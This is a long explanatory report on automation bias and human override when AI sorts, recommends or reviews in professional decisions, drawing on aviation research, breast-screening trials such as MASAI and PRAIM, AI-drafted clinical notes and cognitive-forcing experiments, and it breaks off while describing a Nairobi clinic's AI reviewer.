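# Human override and automation bias when AI sorts, recommends or reviews in professional decisions

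## Where AI stands in a decision, and how reliance on it is measured

AI is now used in many decisions for which a trained person remains responsible. Radiologists read scans with image-analysis software, judges see computed risk scores, welfare caseworkers review files ranked by a program, and recruiters read applications sorted by a model. In most cases the person makes the final decision and may depart from the AI's output. Doing so is called an *override*, whether or not the person is right. The usual argument for this arrangement is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. It can fail if people follow the AI when it is wrong (*over-reliance*) or reject it when it is right (*under-reliance*). Psychologists and engineers were studying both failures in cockpits and process plants long before machine learning reached hospitals, and most of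 the vocabulary comes from their work.

### One scan, three placements

Suppose a chest CT scan shows a small nodule, half hidden behind a blood vessel, that is an early cancer. A hospital can use the same AI model at several points in reading that scan.

In a *first pass*, the model ranks the night's scans by urgency and drafts a report on each before the radiologist arrives. The radiologist sees a scan's place in the queue and the draft report before seeing the image. If the model missed a lung nodule, the draft describes clear lungs. To correct it, the radiologist has to find the nodule without any prompt on the screen and then rewrite a finished paragraph. A hospital could go further and let the model close every scan it scores as normal, in which case nobody would open those scans or have a chance to override the model.

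When the model is a *recommender*, the radiologist sees its answer while deciding. The image opens with a box around the nodule and the words "probably benign", or with no box. The radiologist can still weigh the evidence, but sees the model's answer before forming a view of the nodule. To disagree, the radiologist has to contradict a visible answer and, in some systems, type a reason.

An AI *reviewer* comes in after the professional has made a judgment. For example, a radiologist reads a scan unaided and records "lungs clear", and the model then marks a nodule and raises a query. Agreeing with the model takes more effort than disagreeing, because the radiologist has to reopen a finished case and admit a miss rather than just leave the recorded answer alone. If the model also misses the nodule, it raises no query, and the radiologist may take that as confirmation.

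The order matters partly because of *anchoring*, the influence of the first answer seen or given on the final one. The anchor is likely to be the model's answer when the AI does a first pass or makes a recommendation, and the radiologist's own answer when the AI reviews. One product can also hold two positions, for instance by ranking the morning's scans and then drawing boxes on each scan when the radiologist opens it.

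A reviewer differs from a *second reader*, which is an AI or a person that reads the same scan independently. If the two readings differ, the case goes to *arbitration*, where people settle the disagreement (some screening programmes call this consensus discussion). A reviewer's query instead goes back to the person who may have made the mistake.

### Terms from the cockpit and the control room

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial process control, is a classic statement of the worry about having people supervise machines. It describes plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by to take over. Designers had brought in the computer because it did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check it. But when a computer takes more variables into account, and works faster, than a person can follow, the operator cannot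 verify its decisions one by one and can only judge whether a result looks acceptable. If human judgment was too weak for the task itself, it is also a poor basis for judging the result. Bainbridge called this checking "an impossible task". Vigilance experiments had also shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

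The argument applies only partly to the chest scan, because a radiologist can read the image, which is evidence independent of the model, without reconstructing the model's calculation. It applies most closely in a first pass, when the drafts are nearly always right and the radiologist's job is reduced to watching for the rare wrong one.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in 1996, in research on flight automation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka distinguished the two kinds of error the bias produces. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when the radiologist signs the draft that does not mention the nodule. A *commission error* is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the radiologist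 accepts "probably benign" and sends the patient home.

In one of the report's experiments, 80 students worked at a simulated flight display, tracking a target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and said what to do. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges never did. Of the six unannounced events, students without the aid missed an average of 0.18, and students with it missed 2.44. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. The unannounced events are the stronger evidence, because both groups faced the same events and only the presence of the aid differed. The students could do the task, but having the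 aid made them worse at catching the events it failed to announce.

*Complacency* is an older, related term for paying an automated process less attention than it needs. Researchers treated it separately from automation bias until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed both literatures and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appeared when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with monitoring, and it affected experts as well as novices. In practice, complacency roughly describes how someone monitors the automation, while automation bias describes how they decide. A radiologist who skims the image because the AI's draft looks fine shows some of both.

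People have also neglected good automation. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for over-reliance on automation, "disuse" for its neglect or underuse, and "abuse" for automating a function without regard to the work this leaves for people. They traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, and when it is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was present.

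### Counting what the AI changed

Most organisations that use such systems could easily log how often staff agree with the AI and how often they override it, but neither figure can show whether staff rely on it appropriately. Suppose two radiologists each read 100 scans with a model that is right on 90 of them, and the only possible answers are "nodule" and "no nodule". One overrides the model's ten wrong answers and gets all 100 scans right, while the other overrides ten right answers, accepts the ten wrong ones and gets 80 right. Both have a 90% agreement rate and a 10% override rate. Agreement also includes cases in which the radiologist would have reached the same answer without the model, and so did not rely on it.

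Counting how often people err when the AI is wrong is a misleading measure of reliance because some of them would have made the same mistake alone, as Goddard (2012) pointed out in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. Goddard pooled four healthcare studies, published between 1995 and 2009, that had a comparison group. Three concerned computer readings of electrocardiograms and one concerned computer-generated drug orders. Clinicians who saw the faulty output erred in 231 of 427 cases (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for clinicians who never saw it. The faulty output raised the risk of error by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%), a real effect but much smaller than the 54% alone suggests.

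For an individual decision, Goddard considered the *negative consultation* the clearest measure. In a negative consultation, a person changes a correct first judgment to match wrong advice, so identifying one requires a record of the first judgment, the advice and the final judgment. In a positive consultation, a person corrects a wrong first judgment after receiving correct advice. In four studies of text-based aids from 1999 to 2006, negative consultations occurred in 6% to 11% of cases. The aids ranged from diagnostic programs to reference collections that clinicians searched themselves. In the 1999 study, positive consultations came to 12% and negative ones to 6%, so the aid helped on balance.

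Those tools were very different from current image analysis, but a recent experiment found a similar rate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the output of a cell detector based on FCOS, a neural-network design. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. Of the 560 assisted estimates, 38 (about 7%) were negative consultations and 29 were positive ones. The experts therefore made slightly fewer correct estimates with the detector, even though their average distance from the true percentage shrank. Counting only how often they changed their answer to match the detector's side of the threshold would give 67 changes in 560, which looks like healthy caution.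 Nobody repeated the task without AI, and tumour-cell estimates vary a good deal, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened on any second look.

Low percentages like these also depend on the denominator. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 general practitioners answered 520 prescribing cases with a simulated advice system that was right 70% of the time. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 27 cases, or 5.2% of the total. But the advice was wrong in only 156 cases, and the doctors' initial answers were right about half the time, so wrong advice could have contradicted a right answer in only about 79 cases. If all 27 switches followed wrong advice, the doctors gave up a right answer in about a third of those cases. That fraction is the relevant figure for judging how well doctors resist bad advice, while the 5% figure is relevant for judging how much damage a tool does.

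Another limitation of the measure is that people must answer before they see the advice. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they see or accept advice. When AI does a first pass or acts as a recommender, there is usually no first answer on record, so a rate from a judge-first experiment may understate reliance in those settings.

When the judgment is a number, researchers can measure how far people move towards the advice. The *weight of advice* is the distance a person moved divided by the distance to the advice: (final − first) / (advice − first). A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51 on a variant of this measure that always lies between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as moderate anchoring. Participants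 also moved towards poor predictions, though less strongly. A weight near 0.5 can be reasonable, because it makes sense to average two independent estimates of similar quality, but it is a problem when people give bad advice nearly as much weight as good advice.

### From reliance to accuracy

What an organisation finally wants to know is how often the decision comes out right. Three quantities determine that. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of final decisions that are right when the AI is right, and *w* the share that are right when the AI is wrong. The accuracy of the final decision, *T*, is then

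T = a·c + (1 − a)·w

Under-reliance lowers *c*, and over-reliance lowers *w*. Rejecting a wrong answer does not guarantee a high *w*, because the person may replace it with another wrong answer. For scans that the model closes without human review, *c* is 1, *w* is 0 and *T* equals *a*.

If an AI is right 90% of the time (*a* = 0.90) and radiologists correct half of its mistakes (*w* = 0.50), their final accuracy, *T*, depends on *c*, the share of the AI's right answers they keep. If they keep 95%, *T* = 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.905, slightly better than the AI alone. If they keep only 90%, *T* = 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86, and the hospital would have had more correct readings from the AI alone. The break-even value of *c* is 0.85 / 0.90, or about 0.944.

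Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 scans and the radiologists correct 50 of those errors. To do at least as well as the model alone, they can wrongly override it on at most 50 of the 900 scans it got right, about one in eighteen. If the model is right 98% of the time and they catch the same share of its errors, they correct ten scans and can wrongly override at most ten of 980, about one in a hundred. A more accurate model therefore leaves less room for mistaken overrides. At 90% accuracy, a one-point fall in *c* loses nine times as many correct readings as a one-point rise in *w* gains, so general advice to be more sceptical can easily lower overall accuracy, whereas scepticism helps when it is aimed at the cases the model is likely to have got wrong.

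A single average hides a lot because the two shares can move in opposite directions. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, readers gave their own answer before seeing an AI's heatmap and binary verdict. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) where it was wrong.

Skitka's flight experiment provides all the numbers for the formula. The aid was right on 88 of 100 events, and the aided students averaged 83.03 correct responses on those, so *c* was 0.944, just above the break-even value of 0.936. On the other 12 events they averaged 5.64 correct responses, so *w* was 0.47. These values give a *T* of 0.887, which means the students and the aid together outperformed the aid alone by less than one event in 100.

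These measures require knowing the right answer. Researchers know it in an experiment, but in a hospital, a patient whose scan both the model and the radiologist classify as clear may not be tested again for years. The formula also counts every error equally, but a missed cancer and an unnecessary biopsy are different harms, so a clinic would want to calculate the result for each separately.

### Two tests of success

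People who call human oversight of AI a success may mean that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone (*T* > *a*), or that they do at least as well as the person did unaided. The second test suits a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool, since the alternative is to keep working without it. The first matters when someone proposes keeping a human in the decision to improve accuracy. If giving a person the final say lowers accuracy, catching the AI's errors can't justify the arrangement, though other reasons, such as accountability, might.

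| Study | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, simulated flight tasks, late 1990s | 88% | 83.7% | 88.7% |
| Goddard, simulated prescribing advice, 2012 | 70% | 50.4% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4 diagnosis trial, reviewed by Sánchez | 92% | 74% | 76% |

The flight students passed both tests, although the aid had made them far worse at noticing the events it missed. Goddard's doctors gained eight points but still scored nearly twelve points below the advice they were shown. Judged by the gain alone, the system would be a success, but the gap raises the question of why the doctors turned down so much good advice.

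The last row comes from a randomised trial with GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023 and has long since replaced. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, used the trial to argue that a model's accuracy does not automatically carry over to the clinician who uses it. The two-point difference between physicians with and without the model was well within chance, while the model alone scored far above both groups. Sánchez searched the literature up to August 2026 and reported only this one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, so how physicians perform with much stronger models is less settled than the trial's age might suggest. The trial's scores are marks for diagnostic reasoning, not counts of right and wrong answers, so they cannot be split into *c* and *w*. The scores also do not show whether physicians rejected good suggestions or never got the model to produce them.

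## The case for letting AI go first

The best evidence for letting AI go first comes from breast screening, where the argument starts with a shortage of radiologists. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, and many countries struggle to find enough of them. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in screening, said when enrolment began in 2021 that the lack of breast radiologists was "putting the screening service at risk" (AuntMinnieEurope, *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*).

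Most screening mammograms show no cancer. In MASAI's control group, where radiologists double-read mammograms without AI, they found cancer in five of every 1,000 women. The second reading rarely catches a cancer that the first missed. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, which means reading about 2,300 mammograms a second time to find one more. A program that ranks mammograms by risk would let a clinic use its second readings where cancers are likely. The program doesn't need to read better than a radiologist, as long as it ranks most of the cancers near the top.

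### How MASAI sorted mammograms

MASAI randomised 105,934 women in south-west Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Half had standard double reading, and for the other half the trial used this procedure:

1. Transpara 1.7.0, a deep-learning system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The company had calibrated the scale so that roughly a tenth of mammograms would get each score.
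2. Mammograms scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region, so the two readings were not independent.
3. The radiologist saw the score from the start, both in the worklist and beside the image. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images and switched them on.
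4. The software flagged the riskiest 1% as "extra high risk". Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her, or referred the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

Radiologists read every mammogram, but the score was fully a first pass because it determined how many would read each one and gave them an idea of what to expect. The marks worked more like a review, although they appeared before the radiologist had recorded a decision.

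Lång and colleagues reported how the scores worked out for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | one | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | one | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The case for letting AI go first depends on risk being concentrated in a small share of cases. Here, the 7% of mammograms that got two readers contained 85% of the cancers found.

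### What the trial found

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the full trial found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692.

That cut results almost entirely from the trial's threshold for assigning a mammogram to two readers. Dropping one of two readings for about 92% of mammograms removes 46% of the readings. The overall reduction was 44% because consensus meetings also count as readings and were about equally common in both groups. A programme that assigned two readers to a wider range of scores would remove fewer readings with the same software. Lång and colleagues did not measure the effect on reading time.

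The researchers had to wait for *interval cancers* to learn how many cancers the radiologists had missed. These are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which rules out the 20% increase set as the trial's limit but does not establish a decrease. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

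The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because the trial could only count cancers that screening found or that surfaced before the next round. The 80.5% sensitivity with AI means that screening found 338 of the 420 cancers counted, and the other 82 surfaced later. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer surfaced afterwards (82 against 93). Some of the other 65 or so may be cancers that the next screening round would have caught, and some may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues were encouraged that the cancers involved were mostly small invasive tumours, with no increase in the lowest grade of the most common non-invasive type. Later screening rounds will show how much of the gain is earlier detection.

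Even on a cautious reading, one radiologist with AI did at least as well as two without it for most women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported in 2026 that many Swedish regions had begun to adopt the method. A radiologist pointed out in Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that the method transfers less easily to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram and there is no second reading to save. MASAI's 16 radiologists were also mostly experienced, and all worked at one centre.

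### What a low score does to the reader

MASAI's designers expected and wanted the risk score to influence radiologists, although an obvious objection is that a radiologist who sees "risk score 2" before opening the image will look less hard. Hernström and colleagues called this influence a "beneficial bias" because radiologists should raise fewer false alarms in groups where they know cancer is rare and miss fewer cancers where they know it is common.

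The logic is Bayes' rule, by which the odds of cancer after a finding equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much more often that finding occurs with cancer than without. Suppose a faint shadow is 20 times as common in breasts with cancer. Among mammograms scored 1 to 7, where about one in 5,000 led to a cancer diagnosis, the shadow raises the chance of cancer to about one in 250. Among those scored 10, it raises the chance to about 60%. A radiologist who saw the shadow in both groups would be acting sensibly to recall a woman scored 10 and clear a woman scored 1 to 7, provided the shadow is an equally strong sign of cancer in both. The policy can be right on average and still fail women whose cancers the model has scored too low, because their radiologists start out doubting any sign of cancer they see.

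Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores and marks had caused no harmful automation bias, since false alarms had not risen. But false alarms are evidence only about commission errors. The trial is reassuring about those, because radiologists recalled only 39% of the 655 women whom the software flagged as extra-high-risk, despite the instruction to recall them. The worry about low scores is that they lead to omission errors, which would show up as interval cancers. Interval cancers did not increase overall, but if the marks helped radiologists find cancers among high-scored mammograms, that gain could hide a loss among low-scored ones.

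To separate the two, researchers would have to compare low-scored mammograms read by people who knew the score with similar ones read by people who did not. MASAI did not allow this comparison because nobody ran the software on the control group's mammograms.

How closely radiologists check the AI may also change with time. MASAI's AI arm found 20% more cancers than the control arm among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggested that radiologists were learning to read with AI, and perhaps trusting it more as follow-up tests confirmed its warnings. Lång and colleagues had already warned that proof of safety could lead to over-reliance. The worklist for single reading contained about one detected cancer per 1,000 mammograms, compared with five per 1,000 in ordinary screening. That is close to the conditions in which Bainbridge doubted that anyone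 could stay attentive.

Better software does not automatically solve this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with the newer version 2.1 on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share stayed at about 45% for interval cancers, which surface after a clear result. More than half of the interval cancers would therefore still have scored 9 or lower and gone to a single reader.

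### PRAIM's "normal" label and safety net

PRAIM, a German study of the same period, ran its software on all 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Of these, 260,739 had AI-supported reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, Vara MG, which is used at two points in the decision. Some of the paper's authors worked for Vara, the company that makes it.

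In PRAIM, one model tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms "normal" in the worklist before anyone opened the images. A second model looked for highly suspicious mammograms, but the radiologist did not see its result at first. If the radiologist called such a mammogram unsuspicious, an alert called the *safety net* marked the suspect area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. In this report's terms, the tag is a first pass and the alert is a reviewer. Germany kept two radiologists for every woman, so PRAIM tested whether AI could improve double reading, whereas MASAI had replaced much of it.

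The safety net identified 3,959 mammograms in the AI group. The radiologist had seen nothing suspicious in 2,233 of them, so the alert appeared. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, or 48%. These led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one diagnosis for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues wrote that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may overstate the gain a little, since the other radiologist could have spotted some of them. Outcomes for the women in the 1,156 cases where radiologists rejected the alert were still unknown. Some rejections will have spared a healthy woman further tests, but others may have missed a cancer.

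Overall, the study estimated that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

These estimates depend on a statistical correction, because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. They could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before choosing, and some read the tagged mammograms in the AI viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. The old software had practical advantages for difficult cases, such as zooming all four images together. The control group therefore had a disproportionate share of suspicious mammograms, so unaided reading appeared to find more cancers than it would have in a fair comparison.

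Once the researchers learned of this, they changed their analysis plan. For each mammogram, they estimated the chance, *e*, that it would be read with AI, based on which radiologists were reading and whether the software had tagged it normal. They then used *overlap weighting*, in which a mammogram read with AI counts as 1 − *e* and one read without it counts as *e*. If a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer 95% of the time for a given type of mammogram, each of their AI readings counts as 0.05 and each of their unaided readings as 0.95. This gives the most weight to radiologists who read similar mammograms both with and without AI.

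The correction matters a great deal because weighting roughly doubled the gap between the raw rates, which were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a difference of 0.8%, close to zero, as they hoped. But the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias could remain. I would rely more on MASAI's randomised comparison for the size of the benefit.

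PRAIM is more useful than MASAI for judging whether a normal tag lowers scrutiny, because the software tagged mammograms in both groups but only radiologists using the AI viewer worked with the tags. Among mammograms tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. A shortfall would be expected if the tag lowered scrutiny.

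This is weak evidence, though. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the gap, and they are not adjusted for the radiologists' choice of software. If a radiologist moved a worrying case to the old viewer and it proved to be cancer, that cancer would have counted in the control group. Radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with normal tags (1.2% against 1.1%), which is hard to explain by careless reading alone. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert, but the study could not time the control group, and easy images may take less time anyway. The safety net does not protect women whose mammograms are tagged normal, because it responds only to mammograms that the software rates as highly suspicious.

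Supporters of a first pass can go further and argue from the same data that human reading of mammograms tagged "normal" adds little. In the AI group, reading them led to 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, or 95 recalls per cancer, while accepted safety-net alerts led to fewer than three recalls per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if the software had closed every tagged case unread, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, with 15% fewer recalls and 57% fewer readings. But the estimate omits any cancers that radiologists missed in the tagged cases.

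### Drafts for a professional to sign

The argument from scarcity also applies to writing. Doctors spend hours on reports, visit notes and replies to patients, and software can now draft all three. A professional still reads every draft, so safety depends on what that person corrects.

Some AI drafts are already about as accurate as the documents they would replace. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) had radiologists assess chest X-ray reports drafted by an AI model, MAIRA-X, alongside reports written by radiologists. They judged 97.4% of sentences in the drafts free of errors, against 97.7% in the originals. At least one sentence was faulty in 12.3% of drafts and 11.0% of originals. The drafts were unedited, so the figures suggest that a radiologist would have something to correct in about one draft in eight, but they don't show how often the radiologist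 would correct it.

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested that step with replies to patients. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians in a simulation received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and edited the replies before sending them. The medical reference service epocrates reported that between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. In the accuracy formula, *w* was only about 0.25 to 0.35. The physicians knew that no real patient would read the replies, which may have made them less careful, and the figures do not show how many mistakes they would have made writing from scratch. Still, a failure rate of 65% to 75% is hard to dismiss if a doctor's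 edit is the only safeguard.

In real clinics, professionals often discard the drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025) followed 919 replies at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58% of them, but kept more than a tenth of its text in only 227, about a quarter. In New York, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of their drafts between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Discarding a draft avoids its errors but also loses most of its benefit. An early study of GPT-4 drafts, described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025), found that physicians with access to them spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing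 to Patients* (2026) also reported that errors and unnecessary detail can give physicians more editing to do.

*Ambient scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the visit note, pose a harder problem because the doctor may remember the conversation imperfectly by the time of signing. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation in which Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. They found invented content in 1.47% of sentences and omissions at a rate of 3.45%, and judged 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect care. If errors fell independently, a 30-sentence note would have about an 18% chance of containing a serious invention. Newer models may do better, but when errors are rarer, the doctor has less reason to keep looking for them.

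Human checking can remove most errors when they are easy to see. *For the record*, a 2026 review of such tools, reports that checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. An invented symptom can be harder to spot than a misheard word, which often makes a sentence look odd. The review describes omissions as especially hard to catch because the doctor has to notice that something is missing.

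Doctors do edit these notes, often heavily. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026) found frequent changes to names, doses and details of tests. But records of edits include only the problems that someone noticed, and so do surveys. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a 2026 survey of British general practitioners, 44% of those using the tools said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. 41% said they corrected nearly all of it, and 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. Counting the remaining errors would require comparing signed notes with recordings of the consultations.

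Errors that remain in a signed note can spread. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that staff and software copy, summarise and code the note's contents, and that other AI tools may then use them as input. They argue for measuring safety at that later stage, when a small mistake in one draft may already have reached several parts of a patient's record.

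## The case for judging first and letting AI review

A doctor who edits an AI's draft never finds out what they would have written without it. Alternatively, the doctor can decide first and have the AI check the decision. This saves no work on the first judgment, so it does little for a clinic that is short of radiologists. The argument for it is that it could improve accuracy, because a professional's own answer is evidence about the case, and seeing the AI's answer first can make that evidence less reliable.

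### What an independent answer adds

Seeing the AI's answer first affects how a professional searches for evidence as well as what they conclude. A radiologist who has just read the AI's finding of "clear lungs" already leans toward that conclusion when they open the scan. They may mistake a faint shadow for a blood vessel and stop searching early. Without the AI's answer, they have to search the lungs region by region to reach their own. If they record a nodule where the AI found none, someone can see the disagreement and recheck the scan. Had they seen the AI's answer first, they might have overlooked the nodule and agreed with the AI. That agreement would be weak evidence of clear lungs, because the AI's answer would have influenced theirs.

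Suppose 100 scans each contain a cancer. The AI misses 10 of them, and the radiologist, reading alone, misses 20. The number that both miss depends on how far their errors overlap:

| Relation between the two readings | Cancers both miss |
|---|---|
| Independent errors | 2 |
| Correlated errors, because the same nodules are hard for both | 6 |
| Radiologist sees the AI's "clear" first and usually accepts it | 9 |

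If the radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's, the radiologist catches eight of the ten cases the AI misses, the same share as on any other scans. A radiologist who mostly repeats the AI's judgment catches only one of the ten.

To get the benefit, the radiologist must also accept the AI's corrections. If their errors were independent, an AI reviewer would flag 18 of the radiologist's 20 misses. If the radiologist dismissed seven of those flags, nine cancers would go undetected, the same number as with the echo. If their errors were correlated, dismissing three flags would leave nine undetected. Two independent readings also produce more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans, together they flag almost 10%, and people have to check those scans.

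In practice, physicians' and AI models' errors overlap only in part. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* compared physicians with several language models. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases. Individual physicians named it in 30% to 38% of the cases that a model had missed, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average physician. A stronger model would leave fewer missed cases for a physician to catch. Combining independent diagnoses also helps when they all come from people. In *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) combined diagnoses from ten diagnosticians on each of 1,333 cases, which raised accuracy substantially.

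Recording the first answer also lets an organisation count negative consultations, in which advice changes a right answer to a wrong one. Professionals who decide first practise on every case and get comments afterwards, much as a trainee does. In *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, Macrae (2024) interviewed 35 people who worked on or regulated AI in English healthcare between 2019 and 2021. Some worried about services keeping no staff who could take over if the AI failed. One manager had wanted "just a hand to help spot the errors" from AI.

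### Designs that make people think first

Cognitive forcing came to AI from medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Designers of AI tools commonly do it in one of three ways. They show the AI's advice only on request, delay it so that the person starts thinking while they wait, or ask for the person's answer first, which is the only version that guarantees the person commits to a judgment before seeing the advice.

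Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all three with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. The researchers wrote the answers for a simulated AI so that it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once, some used a forcing design (the delayed version had a 30-second wait), and some had no AI.

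| | Right ingredient, all questions | Right ingredient, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, participants chose the ingredient it recommended 64% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. The forcing design reduced over-reliance, but people with no AI still did far better on those questions.

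The forcing designs also did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right (*c*) fell from about 72% to 67%, while accuracy when it was wrong (*w*) rose from 8% to 27%. The fall in *c* is a rough estimate and could be due to chance, but it would explain why people resisted bad advice better without getting more answers right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is better evidence for making people think than for having them answer first.

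Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They resisted wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least, although average trust and preference did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and immediate advice. The participants who most enjoy effortful thinking benefited most from the forcing designs, yet they were the ones who liked and trusted those designs less. A product team that relied on user ratings could easily remove the feature that prevented errors.

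### AI Consult in Nairobi

Treating patients is very different from choosing ingredients as an online volunteer. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested an AI reviewer in ordinary consultations. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's internship, and often have no specialist to consult.

Penda's first version of the tool, AI Consult, gave feedback when a clinician asked for it. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In January 2025 Penda introduced a version that ran automatically, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each time a clinician finished a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the model checked what they had written. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell offered advice that the clinician could open or ignore. A red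 pop-up required the clinician to acknowledge a serious concern, though they could still leave the decision unchanged.

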